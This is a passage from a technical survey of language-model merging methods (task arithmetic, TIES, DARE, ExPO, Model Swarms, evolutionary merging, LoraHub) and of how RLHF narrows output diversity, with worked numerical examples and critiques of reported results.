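Merging WizardLM and WizardMath by task arithmetic produces a model that follows instructions about as well as WizardLM and does mathematics slightly better than WizardMath. Yu and colleagues count the gain in mathematics as a benefit of DARE, but the merge without DARE scored just as well. DARE helped most where TIES had done damage. In the two-model merge, TIES lost most of WizardMath's ability, perhaps because its sign election favours whichever model has the larger changes. The programming model was a poor choice for merging because it was weaker at programming than WizardLM, and Yu and colleagues conclude that every model should be well trained before merging.

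### Why averaging can work

A model with a single weight w shows why the common ancestor matters. Suppose the loss, a measure of the model's errors, is w², which has one valley with its lowest point at 0. Two training runs that stop at −1 and +1 each have a loss of 1, and their average has a loss of 0. Now suppose the loss is (w² − 1)², which has two valleys. Runs that end at −1 and +1 each have a loss of 0, but their average, on the ridge between the valleys, has a loss of 1.

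Models fine-tuned from the same ancestor usually stay in the same low-loss basin. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP twice and measured the loss at many points on the plane through the ancestor and the two fine-tuned models. They found a single basin, with the lowest loss at a point other than the three models. A high learning rate, which makes each training step larger, can push a model out of the basin, and a greedy soup then excludes that model. Yadav and colleagues note from earlier work that averaging the weights of two networks that share no training can make accuracy collapse.

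This explains averages of models trained for the same task. For models trained for different tasks, the usual explanation is that their weight changes barely interfere with each other. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors from CLIP were mostly close to right angles with each other, except for similar tasks such as reading digits from different sources. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are also almost at right angles. Vectors at right angles can also conflict, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) do by changing the second weight in opposite directions.

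*On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) found that adding two task vectors produced roughly the sum of the internal features that each produced alone. However, when *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) replaced CLIP models with linear approximations of themselves, merges became clearly less accurate, so the nonlinear part of the network contributes to the result. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), this nonlinearity can also produce behaviour that simple addition would not predict.

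### When merging breaks

Fine-tuned models often change the same weight in opposite directions. Yadav and colleagues found these sign conflicts between trimmed task vectors even when they merged only two models, and the share of conflicting weights grew as they added more, up to eleven. TIES prevents the opposing changes from cancelling each other, but it discards some models' changes to do so.

A distant ancestor causes a different problem. WizardCoder-Python-13B is a fine-tuned version of Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 on 500 billion more tokens. WizardCoder's weights are usually within 0.0002 of Code Llama's, but they often differ from Llama 2's by more than 0.01. When Yu and colleagues used Llama 2 as the ancestor and dropped only 10% of the changes, WizardCoder's score on HumanEval fell from 63.4% to zero.

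The random error that DARE adds to a weight has a standard deviation of δ × √(p/(1 − p)), where δ is the size of the weight's change and p is the fraction of changes dropped. Dropping 90% of changes of 0.0002 gives an error of 0.0006, while dropping 10% of changes of 0.01 gives 0.0033, more than five times as much. Developers should therefore measure changes from the models' nearest common ancestor, to keep the changes small. The experiment tested DARE on one model, so it doesn't show how badly plain averaging would work for distantly related models.

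Different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, can also prevent a merge. A model's first layer has one row of weights for each token in its vocabulary. If row 500 represents "cat" in one model and "ing" in another, averaging the two produces a row that represents neither token. Sometimes the tokenizers differ only because developers added a few tokens during fine-tuning, for example to mark the start of a user's message. The first layers then have different numbers of rows, but most rows still match, and it may be enough to merge the shared rows and copy the extra ones from the model that has them.

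### Moving back to reduce the alignment tax

Alignment training often costs a model some of its other abilities, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax. Merging offers a cheap adjustment, because an aligned model and the fine-tuned model it started from define a line through the space of possible weights:

θ(t) = θ_fine-tuned + t × (θ_aligned − θ_fine-tuned)

The merged model equals the fine-tuned model at t = 0 and the aligned model at t = 1. Values of t between 0 and 1 undo part of the alignment training, and values above 1 exaggerate its effect.

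Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tested the points in between. They first fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on conversations, then aligned it to be helpful and harmless. In each round the model wrote several answers to every prompt, a reward model picked the best one, and the model trained on the selected answers. As the reward rose, translation from French and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined. Lin and colleagues tried several remedies, including stopping early, penalizing distance from the starting weights, and training only an adapter, all of which reduced the reward somewhat. At a given reward, averaging the weights preserved more of the other abilities than nearly every alternative. In two of three tests it also beat mixing pre-training text back into the training, even with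 four times as much of that text as alignment data.

The effect of averaging varied across layers. Averaging only the first third of the network improved both the reward and performance on the language tasks, so Lin and colleagues gave each third its own value of t and searched for the combination with the highest reward. On Zephyr-7B-β, an openly available aligned model, this raised the reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. The win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another model judges the answers, rose from 8.1% to 9.3%.

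They recommend a ratio of 0.2 and say it reduces the alignment tax without hurting alignment. In their formula the ratio multiplies the aligned model, so 0.2 would remove four fifths of the alignment training. The claim is easier to believe if 0.2 is the older model's share, and anyone reusing the number should test both readings. *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) found that merging an aligned model with its predecessor does lower the reward. It instead blends the fine-tuning changes into every step of alignment training, rather than merging once at the end.

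### Going beyond the aligned model

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, went the other way along the line. Their method, ExPO, treats the aligned model as a blend of the fine-tuned model and an unknown, better-aligned one, and estimates the unknown model by continuing in the same direction:

θ_new = θ_aligned + α × (θ_aligned − θ_fine-tuned)

If quality was still rising when training stopped, a small further step in the same direction should raise it again. The model gets worse if the step is too long or the training direction was wrong. Zheng and colleagues tried step sizes α from 0.1 to 0.5 and kept the one that scored highest on a reward model not used in training.

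Zheng and colleagues applied ExPO to twelve public models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, and all twelve improved on AlpacaEval 2.0. After a correction for the judge's bias towards long answers, the gains ranged from 0.3 to 4.5 points, with the largest for the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2. InternLM2-20B gained 10.1 points before the correction and 2.4 after it, which suggests that extrapolation had made its answers longer. They acknowledge that ExPO amplifies whatever a model learned in alignment training, including a tendency to write long answers.

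ExPO can also make up for missing data. It raised a model trained on 20% of a set of preference pairs from 12.9% to 21.3% on the corrected measure, above the 17.3% of a model trained on all of them. ExPO raised the fully trained model to 20.2%, so most of that advantage came from extrapolating rather than from using less data. The method requires the weights from before alignment, but at the time the developers of Llama, Gemma and Qwen published only the final versions.

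Both groups tested their methods on Zephyr-7B-β. Lin and colleagues moved the weights back towards the fine-tuned model and gained 1.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, while Zheng and colleagues moved them further away from it and gained 0.9. They cannot both be right about the direction unless the separate treatment of layers explains the difference. The two papers also report different scores for the unchanged model (8.1% and 10.2%), and this gap is larger than either gain. Neither result is reliable evidence that Zephyr's alignment training stopped too late or too early.

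Later work has adapted the idea. *Extrapolation Merging* (2025) extrapolates two fine-tuned models away from their base model and then merges the results. In MoCo, Feng and colleagues use the name ExPO for extrapolating from a merge of the pool's worst models through a merge of its best. That direction may be unrelated to alignment, so MoCo's scores do not measure how well the original method works.

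### Mixing models trained on different rewards

People want different things from a model, but a developer who trains on one combined reward has to choose the balance between rewards before training. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) postponed that choice in *Rewarded soups* by training one copy of a model for each reward and then interpolating between their weights. This method needs only two training runs to offer eleven settings between two rewards, whereas the usual approach of training a new model for each setting needs eleven.

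The method depends on the mixed model scoring at least as high on every reward as the same mixture of the separate models' scores, which developers can check. If one copy scores 8 on factual accuracy and the other 4, the model made by averaging their weights equally should score at least 6.

Rame and colleagues started with LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on instructions and trained adapters on pairs of rewards. For news summaries, one reward favoured completeness and the other factual accuracy. The mixtures met the condition and came close to models trained on weighted sums of the two rewards. The measured gap to an ideal result was 0.367 for the mixtures and 0.340 for the models trained on weighted sums. On summaries of Reddit posts, the mixtures did slightly better, with a gap of 1.176 against 1.186.

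These scores come from reward models, so they don't show that readers preferred the summaries. In several other tasks, the paired reward models all judged whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in how they were built, so those tests provide little evidence about rewards that conflict. A rewarded soup also covers only the preferences that its rewards measure. If nobody trained a copy to be brief, no mixture is likely to suit a user who wants brevity.

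### Merges of public models

Merged models have been common on Hugging Face since early 2024. Yu and colleagues report that other people have used DARE to create hundreds of them, and that popular software packages include the method. Their own merge of two 7-billion-parameter models, supermario_v2, ranked first on the public Open LLM Leaderboard on 28 January 2024. It averaged 75.49 over six tests, compared with 75.29 for WestSeverus-7B, one of the two models it was made from. WestSeverus-7B was still better at mathematics and at avoiding common falsehoods.

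### Larger models and larger pools

Wang and colleagues measured how merging changes with the size of the models and the number of ingredients. For each of seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, they trained nine specialists: five in branches of mathematics, three in sciences and one in programming. They then merged subsets of one to nine specialists by averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE. The score was cross-entropy, a loss that is lower when a model gives the correct next token a higher probability. For k specialists built on a base model of size N, the average loss followed this formula closely:

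loss = F(N) + A(N) / (k + b)

F is a floor on the loss that adding specialists cannot lower, A is the size of the gain available from adding them, and b is a small correction. The floor falls as the base model grows. With nine specialists, the average loss was 0.739 for the smallest model and 0.430 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

The second term comes from averaging. Each specialist's task vector combines a direction shared by all the specialists with its own deviation. The variance of the average deviation and the extra loss it causes both fall in proportion to 1/k, so the first few specialists provide most of the benefit. Wang and colleagues found that merging five specialists gave about 85% of the improvement gained by going from one to nine, and merging six gave about 90%.

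A developer can use the formula to decide when to stop adding specialists. Suppose merges of one, two and four specialists have average losses of 0.60, 0.52 and 0.48. The formula fits these values with a floor of 0.44, A = 0.16 and b = 0. It predicts a loss of 0.46 for eight specialists, so doubling the pool from four would lower the loss by only 0.02. In the experiments, fits to these three pool sizes predicted the losses at other pool sizes well.

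The choice of method mattered less as models and pools of specialists grew. At 32 billion parameters, task arithmetic and TIES did slightly better with up to three specialists, but with eight, all four methods were within about 2% of each other. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) had reached a similar conclusion. The order in which DARE combined the specialists also came to matter little, as the spread in loss fell from about 0.086 to 0.015. Plain averaging is therefore a reasonable first attempt for a large merge.

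The formula describes an average over all possible subsets. In this average, a single specialist has usually trained on a different subject from the one in the test, so a falling curve does not show that a merge beats the right specialist on its own subject. Wang and colleagues also report that merging performed nearly as well as training one model on all subjects at once, and took negligible processor time. That saving applies when the specialists already exist, but if a developer has to train nine of them first, the training takes most of the processor time.

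The main set of specialists was also unusually uniform, because one team trained them all with the same settings on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The same curve appeared with Llama and Gemma models of up to about 9 billion parameters and in a pool of 16 subjects that included Japanese and medicine. Test scores followed the curve less closely than cross-entropy did. On two Llama models, scores rose quickly up to about three specialists and then levelled off, and they varied much more than cross-entropy from one subset to another.

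## Searching the space of weights

A merging recipe such as TIES applies fixed arithmetic to produce one model, whereas a search program produces many candidate models, scores them, and uses the scores to choose new candidates to score. The scores come from a utility function, which can be any procedure that assigns a number to a model, such as measuring its accuracy on 200 examples or averaging a reward model's ratings of its answers. Unlike training, a search doesn't need to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the result, but it has to try many models. Most of the experiments so far used models with about 7 billion parameters.

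### How Model Swarms works

*Model Swarms* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies particle swarm optimization, a search method from 1995, to language models. Each model in the swarm has a location, which is its list of weights, and a velocity, a second list that gives the direction and distance of its movement. The program records each model's personal best, the highest-scoring location the model has occupied. It also records the global best and global worst, the highest- and lowest-scoring locations any model has occupied.

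1. Enlarge the pool by interpolation. The program picks two starting models at random, mixes their weights in a random proportion, and adds the result to the swarm. It repeats this until the swarm is large enough.
2. Score every model, fill in the records, and point each model's velocity at a randomly chosen member of the swarm. If all the models headed straight for the best one, they would soon bunch together and explore very little.
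3. Calculate a new velocity for each model.
4. Move each model by its velocity times a step length, score it again, and update the records.
5. Restart models that are stuck. If a model has not beaten its personal best for five rounds, the program returns it to that location and sets its velocity to zero.
6. Shorten the step by 5% and go back to step 3. The search ends after 50 rounds, or earlier if the global best has not changed for ten. The global best is the finished model.

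The new velocity in step 3 is

v_new = [r₁φ_v × v + r₂φ_p × (p − x) + r₃φ_g × (g − x) − r₄φ_w × (w − x)] / C

C = r₁φ_v + r₂φ_p + r₃φ_g + r₄φ_w

Here x is the model's location, v its old velocity, p its personal best, g the global best and w the global worst. The φ coefficients set how much each influence counts, and the r factors are random numbers between 0 and 1 that the program redraws each time. Dividing by C turns the sum into a weighted average.

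Suppose a model has only one weight. Its location is 0, its velocity is 1 and its personal best is 0.5. The global best is at 2 and the global worst is at −1. The coefficients are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, and all the random factors are 1, so C is 1.

| Influence | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Old velocity | 0.2 × 1 | 0.20 |
| Towards the personal best | 0.3 × (0.5 − 0) | 0.15 |
| Towards the global best | 0.4 × (2 − 0) | 0.80 |
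| Away from the global worst | −0.1 × (−1 − 0) | 0.10 |
| New velocity | | 1.25 |

With a step length of 0.5, the model moves from 0 to 0.625. If it scores higher there than it did at 0.5, the new location becomes its personal best.

The program applies the same calculation, with the same coefficients and random factors, to every weight in a real model. Each new model is therefore a weighted sum of the starting models, with proportions that add up to one. Some proportions can be negative or greater than one, so the swarm can extrapolate as well as average. But with ten starting models, the search can move in only nine independent directions, however many weights the models have.

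To test the effect of diversity, Feng and colleagues filled the swarm's ten places with one model repeated ten times, two models five times each, five models twice each, or ten different models. Averaged over five datasets, ten different models did 35.3% better than ten copies of one. But with ten copies, every difference in the formula is zero and the swarm cannot move, so that comparison shows only that searching beats not searching. Scores also generally rose from two different models to five and then ten, which is better evidence for diversity.

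### What the swarm achieved

Feng and colleagues made the starting pool by fine-tuning Gemma-7B, a small model from Google, separately on ten kinds of instruction data and storing each result as an adapter. They enlarged the pool to 20 and ran the search for up to 50 rounds, usually with 200 validation examples. They compared the result with 12 baselines, including soups and a merge that used DARE and TIES. Model Swarms had the highest test score on all nine datasets. The table gives scores for five of the datasets as percentages, with validation first and test second.

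| Dataset | Best single model | Model Swarms | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 22.0 / 23.7 | 39.5 / 45.9 | 17.5 / 22.2 |
| NLGraph (problems about networks) | 54.0 / 53.5 | 73.0 / 67.2 | 19.0 / 13.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 36.5 / 30.8 | 45.5 / 39.2 | 9.0 / 8.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 55.5 / 53.7 | 60.5 / 58.3 | 5.0 / 4.6 |
| MMLU-pro (harder knowledge questions) | 35.7 / 23.1 | 44.3 / 25.4 | 8.6 / 2.3 |

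The gains over the strongest baseline were smaller, at about ten points on GSM8K and NLGraph and less than two on MMLU and MMLU-pro. Combining models seems to have helped reasoning much more than knowledge, which makes sense if the ten models, all built on Gemma-7B, encoded much the same facts.

The model that finished best had also started best in 10.4% of searches, and had started in the bottom half in 56.9%. If starting rank made no difference, the figures for a swarm of ten would be 10% and 50%. Feng and colleagues conclude that weak models can have hidden expertise that the search brings out, but every model moves towards the same global best, so a model's final weights may depend little on where it started. A more direct test removed the best starting model and searched with the other nine. The result beat the removed model by 35.4% on average over four datasets, so the pool did not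 depend on its strongest member.

They also report that the search produced new abilities. Of the questions that every starting model got wrong, 44.8% were answered correctly by at least one model in the final swarm. Some of those correct answers were probably luck, because when several models change their answers to a multiple-choice question, one of them may pick the right option by chance.

### Cost and overfitting

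A full search scores 20 models on 200 examples in each of 50 rounds, producing 200,000 answers. Five passes of fine-tuning over the same examples would process 1,000 examples, although each would take more computation. Feng and colleagues repeated the search between 200 and 1,000 times with different coefficients and step lengths, and kept the run with the best validation score. At 50 rounds each, those runs would produce 40 to 200 million answers, though many presumably stopped early. Randomly skipping up to 80% of the scoring lowered performance by only 6% on average.

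A developer who runs only one search should expect lower scores than the published ones. The average run scored 58.5% on NLGraph, 36.5% on TruthfulQA and 55.7% on MMLU, which is below the best MMLU baseline of 56.8%. On NLGraph, picking the best run accounted for nearly two thirds of the gain over the best single model. Overall, 73% of runs beat the best baseline.

Picking the best of many scores also favours lucky models. If a model's true accuracy is 50%, its score on 200 random questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Among 1,000 such models whose scores are independent, the highest score would be about 61%, even though all the models are equally accurate. With 70 questions, it would be about 69%. The models in a swarm resemble each other, so their scores are not independent and the real effect is smaller.

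On MMLU-pro, which had only 70 validation questions, the gain shrank from 8.6 points in validation to 2.3 on the test. Feng and colleagues do not mark the improvements on MMLU and MMLU-pro as statistically significant. On the other datasets in the table, most or all of the gain carried over, which is surprising because the search reused the same 200 examples so many times. The likely reason is that the swarm can only change the proportions in which it mixes the starting models, which leaves little room to memorize answers. When Feng and colleagues instead fine-tuned on the same 200 examples, which changes far more numbers, the result scored 27.9% on GSM8K and 45.0% on MMLU. The MMLU score was well below that of the best starting model.

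### When the utility function is a reward model

A search can raise a reward model's score without improving the answers. Feng and colleagues ran the search with three reward models as the utility function, using 200 instructions for validation. One was a general reward model, and the other two averaged its score with a score for length, one favouring long answers and the other short ones. They compared the search with methods including DPO and reinforcement learning.

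| Method | General | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.562 | 0.642 | 0.490 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.574 | 0.641 | 0.527 |
| DPO | 0.617 | 0.682 | 0.599 |
| Model Swarms | 0.621 | 0.770 | 0.639 |

On the general reward, Model Swarms was barely ahead of DPO. Its lead was larger where half the score depended on length, and an answer's length is easy to change. Suppose an answer has a reward of 0.60 and a length score of 0.50, for a total of 0.55. If padding lowers the reward to 0.55 but raises the length score to 0.90, the total rises to 0.725, and the search would select the padded version. That is the intended result if users want long answers, but a general reward model with an accidental bias towards length would have the same effect.

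The final test could not reveal such a problem because the same reward models graded it. The velocity formula also lacks the penalty that reinforcement learning from human feedback applies for moving far from the starting model. A developer can at least score the finished model with a second reward model not used in the search, and have people read some of the answers.

Another experiment did include human readers. Thirteen researchers proposed 16 topics, such as electric vehicles and applying for a PhD. For each topic, Google's Gemini wrote 25 instructions for the search and 25 for testing, and the utility function was Gemini's rating of the answers from 1 to 10. The ratings rose by 17.6% on average. The same researchers compared answers from before and after the search and preferred the later ones 70.8% of the time, which suggests that the search improved the answers and not just Gemini's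 ratings of them. But the readers were told not to worry about facts, which an automatic checker scored separately, and nobody compared the answers with those of a simpler merge.

### Evolutionary merging

Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, had earlier used search to choose the settings of an ordinary merge. To build a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese, they started with one Japanese model and two English mathematics models, all descended from Mistral-7B. They merged the three models with DARE and TIES. For each model, the search adjusted how many of its weight changes to keep and how strongly to count them, making six numbers in all.

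Their search program, CMA-ES, draws a batch of settings from a bell-shaped distribution and scores the resulting merges. It then shifts the centre of the distribution towards the best settings and stretches it in directions that have led to improvement. They ran 1,000 trials on 1,069 problems, or about 1.07 million scored answers, and tested the best merge on 250 other problems.

| Model | Correct, with the reasoning in Japanese |
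|---|---|
| Best of the three source models | 30.0% |
| TIES with standard settings | 4.4% |
| DARE and TIES with standard settings | 35.2% |
| Best source model after fine-tuning on the 1,069 problems | 43.2% |
| DARE and TIES with evolved settings | 52.0% |

The search raised the same merging method's score by nearly 17 points. In the best merge, the strengths of the three models added up to nearly 2, so it amplified their changes instead of averaging them. It also kept an unusually large share of the Japanese model's changes. That model had trained on a further 100 billion tokens, so its changes were probably too large for DARE to drop many of them safely. The search found these values from scores alone, though Akiba and colleagues could have set them by hand if they had known them.

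Much of the improvement came from combining abilities the models already had. WizardMath-7B, one of the source models, scores 83.2% on GSM8K in English but scored only 18.4% on the Japanese test, where an answer counts only if the reasoning is also in Japanese. Its English score is also far above the 45.9% that Model Swarms reached on GSM8K. Even allowing for differences in prompts and base models, training a model of that size for mathematics worked much better than searching between models that were poor at it.

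For validation, Akiba and colleagues translated problems from the GSM8K test set that the final test did not use. The public mathematics models had already trained on the GSM8K training set, so their scores on it meant little. Giving different layers their own settings brought no clear improvement, which they attribute to the small number of validation examples. Adding models unrelated to Japanese or mathematics, such as German and biomedical ones, lowered the score from 50.0% to 48.4% with four extra models and to 40.8% with eight.

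They also searched over the order of layers. The text passes through unchanged layers from two models, and the search decides which layers to include and how much to rescale the numbers passing between them. This alone reached 36.4%. Combining the merged model with the Japanese one in this way reached 55.2%, but the result had 10 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. The gain over the ordinary merge was 3.2 points, which could be chance with only 250 test problems. The weight search also worked on a pair of 13-billion-parameter models, where the merged model scored 31.2% and the better source model scored 13.2%.

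Searching against a public leaderboard risks overfitting on a larger scale. The Automerger project repeatedly picked two of the top 20 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, merged them, and added successful merges to the list. Akiba and colleagues predicted that this would produce models fitted to the leaderboard's tests.

### LoraHub and cheaper searches

*LoraHub* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) searched with only five examples. It drew 20 adapters at random from a collection trained on nearly 200 tasks and used CMA-ES to find a coefficient w for each. The utility function was the loss on the five examples plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients. About 40 steps were enough, or about 200 scored examples in all, and the search took less than a minute on one processor.

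LoraHub combines the adapters' two thin matrices, A and B, separately and only then multiplies them:

(w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …) × (w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + …)

Combining the A and B matrices separately and then multiplying them gives a different result from adding up the adapters' changes. With two adapters and both coefficients at 0.5, this gives ¼(A₁B₁ + A₁B₂ + A₂B₁ + A₂B₂). The two middle products pair matrices from different adapters, which were never trained together. The search can only reject combinations in which these products do harm.

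Huang and colleagues tested LoraHub on 27 difficult tasks with FLAN-T5-large, a Google model with under a billion parameters. LoraHub raised the average score from 27.0 without examples to 34.7. Choosing the single best adapter gave 31.7. Putting the five examples in the prompt gave 37.3 but made prompts about five times as long, while fine-tuning all the weights on them gave 42.1. LoraHub therefore suits a task that is run thousands of times on hardware that cannot handle training.

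Three tasks account for 5.4 of the 7.7 points that LoraHub gained. The original model had scored between 0 and 6.7 on these tasks, far below random guessing on multiple-choice questions. The original model was probably answering in the wrong format, so much of the gain may have come from learning the right one.

Later work has tried to reduce the number of evaluations. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* recommends Bayesian optimization, which uses the scores so far to predict how untested settings would do and tries the most promising ones. The survey reports that this matches evolutionary search with far fewer evaluations, especially when the only settings are mixing proportions. Evolutionary search remains better suited to rearranging layers. Mergenetic, a 2025 software library, lets developers run evolutionary merging without writing the search themselves. *Model Merging*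 (2026) also reports that repeated evaluation uses the most compute, and presents a method that it says drastically reduces the compute needed.

### Searching over roles as well as weights

Model Swarms and the other searches end with one model. *Heterogeneous Swarms* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps all ten models and also searches for the best way to connect them. Each connection adds one model's answer to another model's prompt. The connections never form a loop, and the last model in the sequence gives the final answer.

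The program alternates between a role step and a weight step. In the role step, it starts with ten tables, each giving the likelihood of a connection between every pair of models. It turns each table into a working network, scores it, and updates the tables with the same velocity formula as before. In the weight step, it takes the best network and updates the models' weights.

The weight step requires a score for each model, but only whole networks produce final answers. The program therefore fills the positions in the network with randomly chosen models ten times and scores each arrangement. A model's score is the average of the arrangements' scores, weighted by how many times the model appears in each. If a model fills two positions in an arrangement that scores 0.6, one in an arrangement that scores 0.3, and none in the others, its score is (2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.3) / 3 = 0.5.

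Starting with the same ten Gemma models, this system had the best score on 11 of 12 datasets. It scored 48.1% on GSM8K, against 45.9% for Model Swarms, and 31.2% on MMLU-pro, against 25.4%. The exception was NLGraph, where Model Swarms scored 67.2% and this system scored 66.0%. The system searches over both roles and weights, and leaving out either search lowered every score. On GSM8K, it scored 39.2% when searching only over weights and 36.3% when searching only over roles.

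Feng and colleagues report an average lead of 18.5% over the second-best method on each dataset. A third of that lead comes from GAIA-text, a set of questions for AI assistants, where their method scored 0.250 and the second-best scored 0.143. All the scores on GAIA-text are multiples of 1/28, which suggests that the test had 28 questions and that the two methods answered seven and four of them correctly. Without GAIA-text, the average lead would be about 13%.

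The system also solved 18.1% of the questions that none of the starting models could solve alone. On the remaining questions, it did better than a randomly chosen starting model would have. That is a low standard, since a developer would choose the best model.

The finished network also takes much more compute to run. Each answer requires ten model calls instead of one, and later models must process the outputs of earlier ones. On GSM8K, the extra calls gained 2.2 points over Model Swarms. Removing weak connections shortens the prompts but can undo most of the benefit. On Knowledge Crosswords, a test of linked facts, removing 36% of the connections lowered the score from 45.0% to 35.2%, barely above the best single model's 34.6%.

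## What learning from human feedback leaves out

A search such as Model Swarms can optimize a reward model's score, as reinforcement learning does directly and DPO does indirectly. A higher score often means more helpful answers, but the score captures only part of what people want. Three problems with it are often conflated. First, people disagree, and a single score averages their views. Second, training concentrates probability on the highest-scoring answers, even when the scores are close. Third, the labels may be biased, for instance towards familiar text. Each problem needs its own remedy, since unbiased labels would still average over disagreement, and people who agree could still share a preference for familiar text. Most of the measurements come from models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

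### When people disagree

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. A reward model that fits these judgements scores A higher than B by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. A language model that only maximizes average reward then always writes A. A penalty for moving away from the starting model has little effect unless it is strong. If the starting model gave both answers equal probability and the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1, the trained model writes A 98% of the time. It would reproduce the 60:40 split only at β = 1.

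If 60% of users prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, always writing A is a sensible policy for an unknown user. It pleases 60% of users, whereas randomly writing A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time pleases 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. The policy fails when the user has stated a perspective, when the question calls for several views, or when a researcher wants the model to imitate the answers of a whole population.

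*Modular Pluralism* (2024) describes a composed system for these three cases. It adds six small community models to a large general one. Each community model is a copy of Mistral-7B-Instruct with an adapter trained on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text, taken from either news or social media. All six comment on the user's question, and the next step depends on the aim:

- To cover a range of views, the large model summarizes all the comments in one answer.
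- To follow a stated perspective, the large model picks the comment that fits it best and bases its answer on that one.
- To imitate a population, the system runs the large model once with each comment and averages the six resulting distributions over answers, weighted by each community's share of the population.

Only the last of these needs the large model's token probabilities. The table gives results for the aligned version of ChatGPT. The middle column gives the results when the prompt only asked for diverse values and perspectives.

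| Test | Alone | Prompted for diversity | With community models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a given value supports or opposes an action, or either (accuracy) | 60.0% | 65.9% | 73.0% |
| Predicting the most common survey answer of an American group (accuracy) | 53.1% | 48.9% | 56.4% |
| Distance from the survey answers of various countries (lower is better) | 0.435 | 0.390 | 0.316 |

The community models helped on every test, though the gain on American surveys was only about three points. On a separate test of how many relevant values an answer mentions, the system covered 29%, about 1.5 times as many as the best alternative. Adding community models trained on the cultural norms of different continents raised this to 38%.

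The large model still filters what the others contribute. Across the large models tested, only about half of the community comments appeared in the final answer, and a third of its sentences used nothing from them. The original six community models were trained mainly on Western sources, and they improved agreement with national surveys most for the United States and least for Nigeria. A separate model trained on African or Asian culture improved the match for countries in that region by 5 to 7%. Somebody has to decide which communities get a model and how much weight each one receives. A model trained on partisan news learns what those outlets publish, which may differ from what their readers think.

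### How training concentrates probability

Even if everybody agreed, training could leave a model with little variety. For reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the starting model, the ideal solution is

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one. Suppose a prompt has three good answers, and β is 0.1.

| Answer | Old probability | Reward | Old probability × exp(reward / β), relative to the first | New probability |
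|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.78 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.110 | 0.17 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.027 | 0.04 |

A reward gap of 0.1 means that people would choose the first answer over the second only about 52.5% of the time. Yet training raises the odds of the model giving the first answer rather than the second from 5:3 to about 4.5:1. The chance that two users get the same answer rises from 38% to 65%.

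The value of β determines how much a small gap between rewards matters. At β = 1 the new probabilities would be about 0.53, 0.29 and 0.18, close to the old ones. If the three rewards were equal, the probabilities would not change at any β. Training also does not always narrow the output. With the rewards in reverse order, the probabilities become 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, and two users get the same answer 40% of the time, barely more than before. Training concentrates the output most when the reward favours answers that were already likely, and biased labels can produce such a reward.

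### A preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who label preference pairs favour typical text. They point to psychological research in which people liked what they had met before and judged easily processed text to be more truthful. Their model of the reward for an answer is

reward = true quality + α × log(old probability)

plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Here the old probability, from the base model, stands in for how typical the text is. Substituting this reward into the solution above gives

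new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ × exp(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

When α = 0, there is no bias and the formula is unchanged. When α equals β, γ is 2 and training squares each old probability before rescaling, so three equally good answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 end up at about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Familiarity breaks ties between equally good answers, so the effect should be largest for jokes, stories and other requests with many good answers.

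To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Across 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 using another's, each with a margin of 0.07.

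This is good evidence that probability correlates with rated helpfulness, but equally correct answers can differ in clarity, grammar and organization. A base model probably gives clear text a higher probability than muddled text, so some of the measured bias may be a reasonable judgement of quality. The size of α also doesn't show how much narrowing to expect, because Zhang and colleagues estimated it from the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

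If labellers are biased toward conventional answers, collecting more of the same labels will not remove that bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about preference data in general, since even a perfectly estimated reward would still favour the conventional answers that labellers prefer.

### Measured losses of variety and calibration

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, an early study from 2023, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared fine-tuning on examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and best-of-N, which generates several answers and returns the one with the highest reward. They reported a trade-off between handling unfamiliar inputs well and producing varied output.

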